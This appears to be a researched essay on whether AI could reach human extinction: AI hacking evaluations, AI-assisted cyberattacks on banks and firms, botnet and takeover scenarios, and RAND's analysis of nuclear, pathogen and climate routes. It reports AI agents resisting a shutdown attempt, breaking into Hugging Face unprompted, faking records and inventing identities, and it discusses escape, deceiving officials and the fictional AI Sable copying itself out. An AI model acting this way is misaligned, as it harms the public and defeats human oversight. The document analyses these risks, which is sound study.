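| Persistence | Days of work on impossible tasks, and a new message board after OpenAI wiped the old one | Whether agents would go as far with solvable tasks and working safeguards | An agent fighting a person's attempt to shut it down |
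| Unrequested sub-goals | Breaking into another company, faking records, inventing online identities | Whether poor instructions or learned habits matter more | A plan to remove people's control over AI |
| Coordination | About 700 agents in one attack, with coordinators and volunteers | How much the coordination helped | Agents recruiting people as lasting allies |
| Lasting goals | Notes and tools that later agents picked up and used | Whether training leaves a general disposition to cheat | One aim that an agent pursues across unrelated tasks |

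## What can AI already do to digital infrastructure?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were out of its systems within two days. One incident is little evidence of how much damage AI could do to digital infrastructure, meaning the networks, software and data centres on which banks, hospitals and communications run. Researchers have measured some of the skills needed to do such damage in simulations, and criminals and spies now use AI against real targets. Dario Amodei has warned that AI agents might soon take over the internet, but that would go well beyond anything researchers or attackers have done with AI.

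### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a mock-up of an organisation's computer network that people or programs can attack without harming anyone. The attacker has to get from one machine to the next, collecting passwords and access rights. This makes a range a harder test than ExploitGym, where each task involves a single flaw.

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Its seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only about two more than Opus 4.6's average,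 so most of the improvement came from the three complete runs.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the April version. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But the newer version also became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had got stuck in that range's ordinary IT systems, so its ability to attack the industrial equipment wasn't tested.

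Both ranges are easier to attack than a real company's network. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for attacks, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing defenders could matter. Suppose a model would finish a 32-step attack 60 percent of the time with no defenders, but at each step there is a 5 percent chance that a defender notices and removes it. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed is 0.95³², or about 19 percent, so the attack would succeed about 12 percent of the time. An attacker would probably fail against a single target, but could expect to break into more than 20 of 200 similar ones.

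AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that the 80 percent horizon was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. However, only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI, like METR, has therefore reached the limit of what its tasks can measure.

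OpenAI makes a stronger claim about its own model GPT-6 Astra, which it classed on 1 September 2026 as "Critical" for hacking, the first of its models at that level. The level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rulebook it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra was this capable.

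If OpenAI is right, Astra can beat actively defended targets, which AISI could not establish for Mythos Preview. The evidence from outside the company is weaker, because AISI saw Astra complete attacks only in a simulation. The framework covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so "Critical" does not mean capable of causing extinction.

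### Attacks on real targets

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Veiga recalled that Anthropic said the hackers very likely belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The hackers got into only a few of their targets, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

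A year later such campaigns are common. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike found that a group linked to China targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October 2026. The group used ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides a break-in among several agents. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine of the organisations, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

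Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes a similar campaign, in which one person or a small team attacked at least 19 organisations and breached 10. The attackers often gave the AI little more than a web address and a one-line goal. Investigators at Palo Alto Networks concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks and the range of targets, but had not made the attacks more sophisticated. The agents exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and old, unpatched flaws.

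Skilled hackers' working hours used to limit how many organisations they could attack at once, and many organisations were safe mainly because nobody had got round to attacking them. Victims also have less time to respond. In one campaign against schools and universities, an agent that had gained a foothold copied passwords from several machines and exported a database in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

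People chose the targets in all these campaigns. A Google researcher told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved. That may be true of hacking by criminals and spies, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

South Korean officials have confirmed the autumn attacks on the country's banks. Seven financial firms had reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people since late September, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). President Lee Jae Myung told his cabinet on 6 October that "signs have emerged" of AI use in some of the attacks, as The Business Times' *South Korea investigates possible use of AI in hacks on its banks* (2026) reported.

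CrowdStrike published its evidence the next day. It had found the attacker's own records, which showed that the attacker had used ARTEX to break in and asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* adds that CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker acting for money. The attacker went in through systems for employees, contractors and loan agents and left the banks' core networks alone. South Korea's financial regulator saw no sign that the leaked data could be used directly for payments, though it warned of telephone fraud.

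The French banking group Crédit Mutuel Arkéa lost more money, but AI's part in the theft is much less certain. TechRadar's *French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa hit in cyberattack* (2026) reports the company's statements that thieves got in through one of its service providers and transferred money from the bank's own account. The transfers began on Sunday 1 November, and nobody noticed until Tuesday. The group's president, Julien Carmona, told the news agency AFP that the loss was close to 100 million euros, about 1 percent of the group's equity, and that advanced AI had probably helped the thieves (24 Chasa, *Хакери откраднаха близо 100 млн. евро от френска банка*). *ИИ помог украсть 100 млн евро?* (2026) points out that the bank has published no evidence that AI was involved, and thieves were breaking into contractors and laundering money through cryptocurrency long before they had AI.

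People are now quick to suspect AI when computers fail. In November 2026 the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might be behind disruptions at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the organisations found other causes: a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft, a router installation at the aviation agency and a software bug at the bank.

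Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, thinks that attackers may gain only a temporary advantage from AI. There is good reason to expect this, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that makes the software, and the company can run the model before it releases the program. One repair then protects every customer who installs it.

The difficulty is getting customers to install a software fix. In October 2026, hackers took control of refrigerators in French supermarkets. Danfoss, one of the makers, had fixed a known flaw in its equipment the year before, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets*. But Rediff News' *Cyberattacks result in food spoilage across European supermarkets* reported that, according to Danfoss, most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received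 updates. So attackers might keep their advantage over refrigerators for decades, compared with weeks over a bank that repairs its software promptly.

Banks can also limit the damage by shutting down systems. The chief technology officer of the Dutch bank ING says the bank does this as soon as something looks wrong, because it considers an intrusion worse than losing a service for a few hours (PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026)). Hospitals and power companies have less freedom to do this.

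### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Amodei published his warning on 12 September in an essay arguing for slower AI development, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (2026). He described a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He worried that in six to 12 months it "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. He was warning about what a swarm might be able to do between March and September 2027, not predicting that one would do it.

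A botnet is a group of computers that an intruder controls without their owners' knowledge. Large botnets existed long before AI agents. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards, and in 2016 a botnet of hijacked cameras and home routers made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many Americans for much of a day. If taking over the internet means running a program on a very large number of machines, it has already happened on a smaller scale. It would be far worse if the program controlled which messages got through, or if people could never get their machines back.

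Amodei's estimate of the damage fits the milder meaning. He wrote of hundreds of billions of dollars, which is at most a few days of world economic output, at roughly 300 billion dollars a day. If nobody could use the internet for a month, the cost would surely be much higher. But he added that the damage could keep growing as AI became more powerful.

To build a persistent botnet, a swarm would have to escape its developer's closed environment, break into other organisations, obtain computers to run on, spread, and survive attempts to remove it. The July agents did the first two but depended on OpenAI's computers throughout.

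Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes how a system might escape that dependence. It could rent computers from a cloud company, or use someone else's without their knowledge, and then get more machines by hacking them or finding money to pay for them. "They can't unplug you," he says in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. No AI system is publicly known to have completed all of these steps.

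John Thickstun of Cornell University objects that the swarm would need an enormous amount of computing power, and that advanced chips are scarce. He told CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that an AI would need human help to get many more of them. Hijacked cameras and home routers are much too weak to run a frontier model, so they could only carry out instructions from a model running somewhere else. Help Net Security describes this arrangement in the attacks on schools, where the program on the victim's computer contained no AI and only followed the instructions it received. If defenders found and shut down the machines running the model, such a botnet would stop receiving instructions.

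Computing power is less of an obstacle to a single break-in. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. At an illustrative price of 30 cents per million tokens, that costs $420, which a criminal could easily afford. Breaking into a million organisations with the same effort would cost $420 million, and somebody would notice spending on that scale. A swarm could avoid most of this expense if it found one flaw shared by millions of machines, because a simple program could then exploit the flaw on all of them.

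Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, doubts that such a flaw could compromise the whole internet. Its millions of routers come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems, so there is "no central switch to flip", he told CBS News. His objection is strong for the internet as a whole but weaker for an attack on the few cloud and software companies that a large share of the world's businesses depend on, because those companies have something close to a central switch for their own customers.

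Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, considers the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue, according to Gulf News. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* also quotes him as saying that the arguments for AI doomsday "don't really hold water", though he was talking about such scenarios in general and not about Amodei's botnet.

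He is right that an escape from a badly secured test is little evidence of how a swarm would do against well-guarded networks. But Hugging Face was an ordinary company with its own defences, and the agents got in anyway. Amodei can fairly conclude that a more capable swarm would threaten many ordinary companies. Nothing agents have done so far shows that a swarm could hold the entire internet, or keep what it had seized while the owners tried to get it back.

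A swarm could do great harm long before that. As Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News, "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster".

### From an outage to deaths

The October attack on French supermarkets is evidence against the view that a superintelligence's effects would be confined to computers. The hackers used software, with no robot involved, to raise refrigerator temperature settings in hundreds of stores. The warming lasted about six hours, ruined hundreds of tons of food and set some refrigerators on fire, according to LBC's *Hackers target three blood bank cold storage sites in France*. Nobody has established whether the hackers used AI, and specialists think they probably used traditional methods.

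On 2 November hackers did the same to three French national blood service stores holding plasma for transfusions and medicines. Alarms went off, and staff on duty moved the blood to refrigerators that were not connected to the network, a spokeswoman said in *French blood banks hit alongside cyberattack on European supermarkets* (2026). The service lost no blood products and found no harm to anyone's health, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Target French Blood Storage Systems, Reportedly Setting Temperatures to 110°C*.

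Hospitals often have no spare system to use when an attack locks their computers. Doctors wait longer for test results, ambulances drive to hospitals further away, and nurses may not know which drugs a patient has already had. Health economists at the University of Minnesota estimated that such attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. These deaths are hard to count because the patients were already ill.

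Water systems fail more slowly. If hackers disable the computers at a treatment plant, trained staff may be able to run the pumps by hand. If the pumps stop, pressure in the pipes falls and dirty water can seep in. Dialysis patients are among the first in danger, because a single session uses more than 100 litres of clean water. Minnesota and Michigan reported cyberattacks on water systems in the summer of 2026.

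A long enough power outage disables most other infrastructure. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off power to more than four million homes in Texas, some of them for several days. The state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Most of the victims froze, while others died from carbon monoxide produced by improvised heating or because medical equipment they depended on stopped working. The same death rate across the world's population would mean about 70,000 deaths. The rate would be far higher in a blackout of several months, because generators would run out of fuel and shops would run out of food.

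Recovery time therefore matters more than the number of computers that fail on the first day. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. Flights stopped, and hospitals, banks and government offices lost their systems. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to restart many machines by hand. About 97 percent of the affected computers were working again within a week.

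The technicians in 2024 were dealing with a faulty file, which could not reinfect a repaired machine or damage the backups. A persistent botnet might do both, and recovery could then take much longer. People can still restore service quickly where they can bypass the computers. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand within about six hours. A company loses that option if it automates its substations and lets go of the people who know how to operate them.

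### What would have to be added

A digital attack could kill a great many people without coming close to killing everyone. Attacks on power grids, water, transport and banks "could cause chaos and lives lost", as Gulf News puts it, but might not mean the end of humanity. To cause extinction, the failure would first have to be worldwide. The Texas blackout, for example, killed fewer people than it might have because neighbouring states still had fuel, food and hospitals.

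The disruption would also have to last. People can repair a grid that software has switched off, but if an attack burns out large transformers, they may wait years for new ones. The attacker would have to keep defeating repairs everywhere, even where engineers had disconnected their equipment from any network. The planning agent that Carlsmith fears would differ from an ordinary worm in this respect.

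Even a permanent worldwide blackout would leave survivors. More than two billion people do not use the internet, and roughly 700 million have no electricity at home. Many of them would still suffer, because they buy imported grain or use fertiliser from distant factories, and famine could kill a large part of humanity. But some people grow their own food by hand and drink from wells without electric pumps. An attacker would need some other means to kill them, such as a pathogen, nuclear weapons or robots.

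## What would killing everyone take in the physical world?

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and explained it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They studied whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would ever try. A collapse of civilisation that left survivors did not count as extinction.

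The team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They examined scenarios involving nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but finding all three unconvincing would not prove it, since a fourth method might still work.

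Vermeer thinks a population of a few thousand could eventually revive the species. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so an attacker who left 4,000 survivors would have killed all but about one person in every two million and might still have failed to cause extinction.

### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. To cover all the world's land, each warhead would have to destroy an area about the size of Connecticut, far more than any warhead in service can.

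Fallout and cold would kill many more people than the explosions. But Vermeer's team found that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Climate scientists estimated in 2022 that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which would leave roughly three billion alive.

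The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons. By contrast, Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a republished CNN article, describes these weapons as "generally understood to be capable of killing off all human life".

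The team considered three ways in which AI might lead to a nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in the decision to launch. An AI could deceive the people who make that decision, with propaganda about the enemy or with false technical data. An AI could also seize control of the weapons.

Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, needed somebody to carry it in on a USB drive. This isolation is a good defence against an AI seizing the weapons, but it protects less well against deception, because the people who can order a launch depend on information from outside. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way, and the officer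 on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI that could fake such a warning might start a war without access to a launch system.

### Engineered pathogens

Disease is the case Vermeer's team could not rule out, but high lethality alone is not enough to cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A city the size of London would have about 900 survivors, who could find one another and start again.

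The team concluded, however, that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle would then be the people the disease never reached. If it killed everyone it infected, but one person in 10,000 lived in a community that isolated itself in time, about 830,000 people would again survive. Making the disease deadlier would not reduce that number.

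Isolation has worked before. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa kept ships away, and nobody there died of the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. But isolation only works if a community learns of the danger before the disease arrives.

An AI trying to kill everyone would therefore have to find the isolated groups and kill them some other way, while the people who ran its power stations were dying. The RAND team considered a scenario in which an AI sprayed a virus from drones, and judged that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". It could not determine whether the scenario presented a likely extinction risk.

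They also warned against judging each method alone. An attacker might use a second weapon on the people who survived the first, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The 800,000 survivors in Vermeer's example would have a chance, but no guarantee, of rebuilding.

### Gases that heat the planet

Vermeer's team did not consider ordinary climate change an extinction threat, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave people nowhere on Earth to live.

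He points out that this is less than the mass of plastic people produce every year. The comparison makes the task sound easier than it is, because the plastics industry took decades to grow and has factories all over the world. An AI that needed 300 million tonnes and gave itself 20 years would have to make and store 15 million tonnes a year without anyone questioning the material's purpose, then release it all at the end.

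Scientists who monitor the atmosphere might notice much sooner. In 2018 they reported that somebody was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. If the AI's factories leaked one part in a thousand, they would release 15,000 tonnes a year. To stay hidden, the AI would also have to falsify the monitoring stations' data or control the governments that would act on their findings.

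According to The Sociable, the researchers called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis" but could not say what AI would contribute to it. A large country could in principle do the same without AI, though it would have no reason to.

### Four things the AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI could not carry out any of these plans unless it had four things:

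1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means to launch missiles
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing until it was too late to stop
4. the ability to keep operating without people to support it

Systems of the second kind are called cyber-physical because their computers control physical equipment. The fourth requirement seems less important for the gases than for a pathogen, since gases already in the air would keep heating the planet after the AI stopped working. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

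Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, disputes the first requirement. He told CNN that escaped AI systems would not have to want anyone dead. If they did not care about people and had a goal that more computers would serve, he said, they would by default "transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". People have wiped out species this way by draining marshes or clearing forests for farmland. But most of those species lived in only a few places. People live almost everywhere, as do rats, which have survived centuries of people trying to kill them.

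Machines would therefore have to change conditions across the whole planet, for instance by heating it through their energy use. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Machines would have to use roughly 70 times as much to add as much heat as greenhouse gases from human activity trap today. If their energy use started at 20 terawatts and doubled every year, they would reach that level in about six years, and three or four more doublings would make most of the planet too hot for people. This would not violate any physical law, but world energy use has lately grown by only a percent or two a year.

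The RAND team and Soares describe different stages. The team asked what an AI could do with today's weapons and factories, and found that nobody could cause extinction with them by accident. Soares imagines an AI that already has an industry larger than humanity's. Extinction could then happen by accident, but only because the AI has already acquired the physical control and independence that RAND lists.

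### Help in the laboratory

Making a pathogen takes practical skill as well as instructions. In the summer of 2025, researchers tested how much AI helps with the practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks were standard laboratory procedures that together resembled producing a virus.

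Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the other group. The difference was about four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around that estimate ran from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. A 1.4-fold improvement at each of three steps would make the whole sequence about 2.7 times as likely to succeed, but the trial's main result showed no such gain.

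The trial is reassuring about novices who used the models of mid-2025, but much less informative about trained scientists or later models. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Although Anthropic was assessing its own product, the two judgements are consistent, because experts who already have the manual skills may gain more from good advice.

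Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told CNN that this kind of work is like building Lego without instructions. The temperature, the order of the steps and the surroundings all have to be right, he said, and one misplaced piece can make the whole thing collapse. He argues that if a good design were enough, developing new drugs would be easy.

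Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replies that an AI could get someone else to do the work. People already ask models which experiments to run, and he finds it easy to imagine a smarter model tricking a scientist into building and releasing a virus. Soares suggests that the AI might instead use an automated laboratory and need no scientist. A badly designed virus would fail whether a person or a robot made it, so the AI would have to run experiments and learn from the failures. Each round would take time and supplies that somebody might notice.

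Xing also thinks that laws and the police are doing "a fantastic job" of controlling the materials. He says that instructions for chemical weapons are on the internet, yet such weapons are rare. He is right about that, but the controls have failed before. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that could not make an effective biological weapon, did make the nerve gas sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995. That attack required a purpose-built plant and trained chemists, and it came nowhere near the scale of extinction.

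### Help from people

Until robots can do the physical work, an AI would need human helpers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford, reported that AI changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

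The study shows that AI can beat skilled professionals at persuading people to donate, but not that it can talk people into acting against their most basic interests, such as by helping to kill their own families. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to an earlier charity experiment also applies here, because many people like to give.

An AI might not have to persuade people to help it kill everyone, because they could help without knowing what their work was for. Most of the workers on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did not know what they were making. An AI with enough money could likewise pay one company to build a tank, another to supply a chemical and a third to rent out a warehouse, and give each of them a plausible but false reason.

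Keeping such a plan secret is harder. A government and an army protected the Manhattan Project, and Soviet spies still got in. In July, AISI's agents tried to trick a software maintainer with invented identities and failed. A plan that took 20 years and employed thousands of people would give engineers, accountants and inspectors many chances to ask questions. They would be less of a threat to an AI that already controlled what they read or the officials they would complain to.

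### Robots, and machines without maintainers

Robots could replace human helpers. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) compares the millions of robots already in use, including drones and driverless cars, to limbs that an AI might one day control. An attacker who found a flaw that many of these robots shared could take control of them all at once. The paper warns that, in the future, millions of robots may be only "a software update away" from serving an adversary.

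The most detailed attack in the paper, on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, would be a national catastrophe for the United States, but almost everyone on Earth would survive it. In the scenario, hijacked vehicles and drones set fire to fuel tanks and block the roads to keep emergency services out. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container traffic. Repairs might take longer if robots had already replaced the people who knew how to do them.

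Vermeer and his co-authors think someone could plausibly build a generally capable robot in the near future, but that many problems remain before the AI models behind such robots are practical. Scripps News points out that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Soares worries about Musk's larger plan, in which robots build energy plants and factories, and the factories build more robots. He thinks people could pass the point of no return and find out only when they tried to switch the machines off.

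Parts of this loop have existed for a long time. The Japanese company Fanuc has a factory in which robots build other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days without supervision. But other companies make the metal, the motors and the chips, and people deliver them. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and it buys parts from thousands of suppliers. To survive without people, a robot industry would have to replace that whole network, including the mines.

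An AI might keep running for a while on the equipment it had. If 9 percent of the chips in a data centre failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after seven years. Electricity and cooling would probably fail much sooner, because fuel runs out, pumps wear out and storms bring down power lines. The AI might have only days unless it had a small workforce of robots to keep the power on, in which case seven years might be long enough to hunt for survivors.

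An AI's dependence on human engineers gives people some protection. An AI that wanted to keep running would have a strong reason to keep the engineers alive until robots could do their work, which is why the AI in *AI 2027* waits. This protection would gradually disappear as companies automated repairs to save money. It also wouldn't work against an AI that did not care about its own survival, although such an AI would probably stop running before it had killed everyone.

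Vermeer and his co-authors recommend that manufacturers build robots for particular jobs. A robot that can only weld car doors cannot repair a power line or search a forest for survivors. But buyers may prefer one robot that can do everything, and the paper concedes that few restrictions would come without an economic cost.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), an organisation that studies and campaigns on such risks, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that Vermeer's team looked at the problem in the wrong order. It points out that conquerors seldom begin by killing everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one for every 8,000 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. If an AI could take power with so few deaths, it could then cause extinction by any means and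 at any pace it chose.

Later events in the Netherlands support part of this argument. Control of the country gave the occupiers Dutch records, officials and railways, which they would never have had on the battlefield. They used these to deport the country's Jews, and murdered about three quarters of them. Yet thousands survived in hiding, and the occupation ended because foreign armies defeated Germany. If AI systems had taken over the whole world, no foreign army would be left to end the occupation.

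A commenter objected that the article changes the question from extinction, which RAND had asked about, to loss of control. The Observatory's point still matters for extinction, because an AI in power would find three of RAND's four requirements much easier to meet. It could order people to build robots or chemical plants, and it would not need to hide. But the Observatory has not shown that an AI could take power, and it admits that its scenario is speculative. Being in power also would not give an AI a reason to kill everyone. Rulers have usually wanted subjects, though mostly because they needed people to work and fight for them, and an AI might not need people for that.

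Christiano's second Hinton lecture is about how AI systems might take power. Introducing the lectures, Wiblin lists the advantages he expects them to have: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. BetaKit reported that Christiano argued that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. They could attack networks, run manipulation campaigns and take over robots.

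He also thinks people would find it hard to shut such systems down. A country or company that switched off its AI would fall behind rivals that kept theirs, and the AI could disrupt attempts to agree on a shutdown. So although AI still needs people to keep it running, people might soon be unable or unwilling to manage without it.

Hacking is the best supported of his four advantages, and there is some evidence for persuasion. The case for robots and new weapons rests on his forecast of what far more capable systems could do. Even if he is right about all four, that would explain how AI systems might defeat governments, but not how or why they would find and kill everyone in remote areas.

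### Methods nobody can list

Soares answers all these obstacles more generally. He told CNN that the worry is an AI that can start from almost nothing and end up with more advanced technology of its own, rather than one that "takes our nukes". Russell makes a similar point when he remarks that chimpanzees could not list the ways in which humans might wipe them out. A chimpanzee might think of biting and throwing stones, but not of rifles or logging companies.

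The comparison is a fair warning against relying on a list of methods. RAND looked at three, and nobody has shown that a cleverer attacker would be limited to them. But chimpanzees still exist, even though humans could easily have killed them all. Their numbers have fallen mainly because people hunt them and clear their forests, and their survival now depends on humans. Their situation illustrates loss of control better than extinction, though it also shows how a species can come close to extinction without anyone planning it.

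Yudkowsky and Soares often use chess instead. They argue that someone playing against Stockfish can safely predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. They are right, but Stockfish wins because it starts with a full set of pieces. If it had only a king and its opponent also had a queen, it could not win, however well it played. The argument from confinement amounts to saying that software starts with only a king. Its critics have to show that hacking, money and human helpers would be enough for software to win.

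In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story to try to show what killing everyone would take. An AI called Sable copies itself to computers outside the company that made it, obtains money and computing power, and works through people who do not know whom they are working for. It causes a pandemic that gives people cancer, and desperate governments give it more computing power to look for cures. Robots replace the missing workers. Eventually Sable no longer needs people and remakes the planet with technology that nobody alive understands.

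The story addresses RAND's obstacles more carefully than some critics acknowledge. Sable needs people at first, so it keeps them alive and gets them to help, but it no longer needs them before the end. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration and say that real events would differ. It makes the claim easier to examine, but an invented story cannot be evidence that its steps would work, and the last step depends on technology that nobody has built.

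Xing calls this kind of appeal to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving". He accepts it in casual conversation, but wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone makes laws. According to the L.A. Times, Vermeer has gone further and said that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events will unfold.

Carl Shulman, who thinks an AI takeover is a real danger, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people can name the routes open to an AI, such as hacking, controlling robots and bargaining with human factions, and ask how effective each would be in the AI's position. They can do this even though nobody can say in advance which software flaw it would exploit or what the genetic sequence of a new pathogen would be. In the same way, a chess student can learn why a strong position leads to checkmate without knowing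 which moves the champion will play.

In 1942, physicists in the American bomb programme worried that an atomic explosion might cause extinction by igniting the atmosphere, as Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it. They could calculate this because they knew a good deal about how nuclei react. Nobody has equations for predicting what a superintelligence could invent, but researchers can calculate what killing everyone would physically require, as RAND attempted to do with its figures for warheads, survivors and gases.

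The argument that a superintelligence would find a way to kill everyone is a reason not to call extinction impossible, but it is not evidence that such a way exists. If supporters use this argument to answer every obstacle, no discovery about laboratories, robots or human survival could count against their claim.

They can avoid this by saying how far intelligence would reduce the physical work. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies to Pinker's point about the need for experiments, but does not say how many a more intelligent machine would have to run. Christiano has addressed this more directly. According to Mowshowitz, he expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience.

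Researchers could test that expectation on harmless problems by asking successive models to develop a new battery material or run a small factory, then counting the failed experiments and requests for human help. If each generation needed far fewer than the last, an AI with only limited access to the physical world would look more dangerous. If better models still needed nearly as many, Xing and Pinker would have good evidence that the physical world slows down even a very intelligent AI.

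The table lists the links between control of computers and the death of everyone. An AI would not need every link for every method.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers without human direction | Shown | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 |
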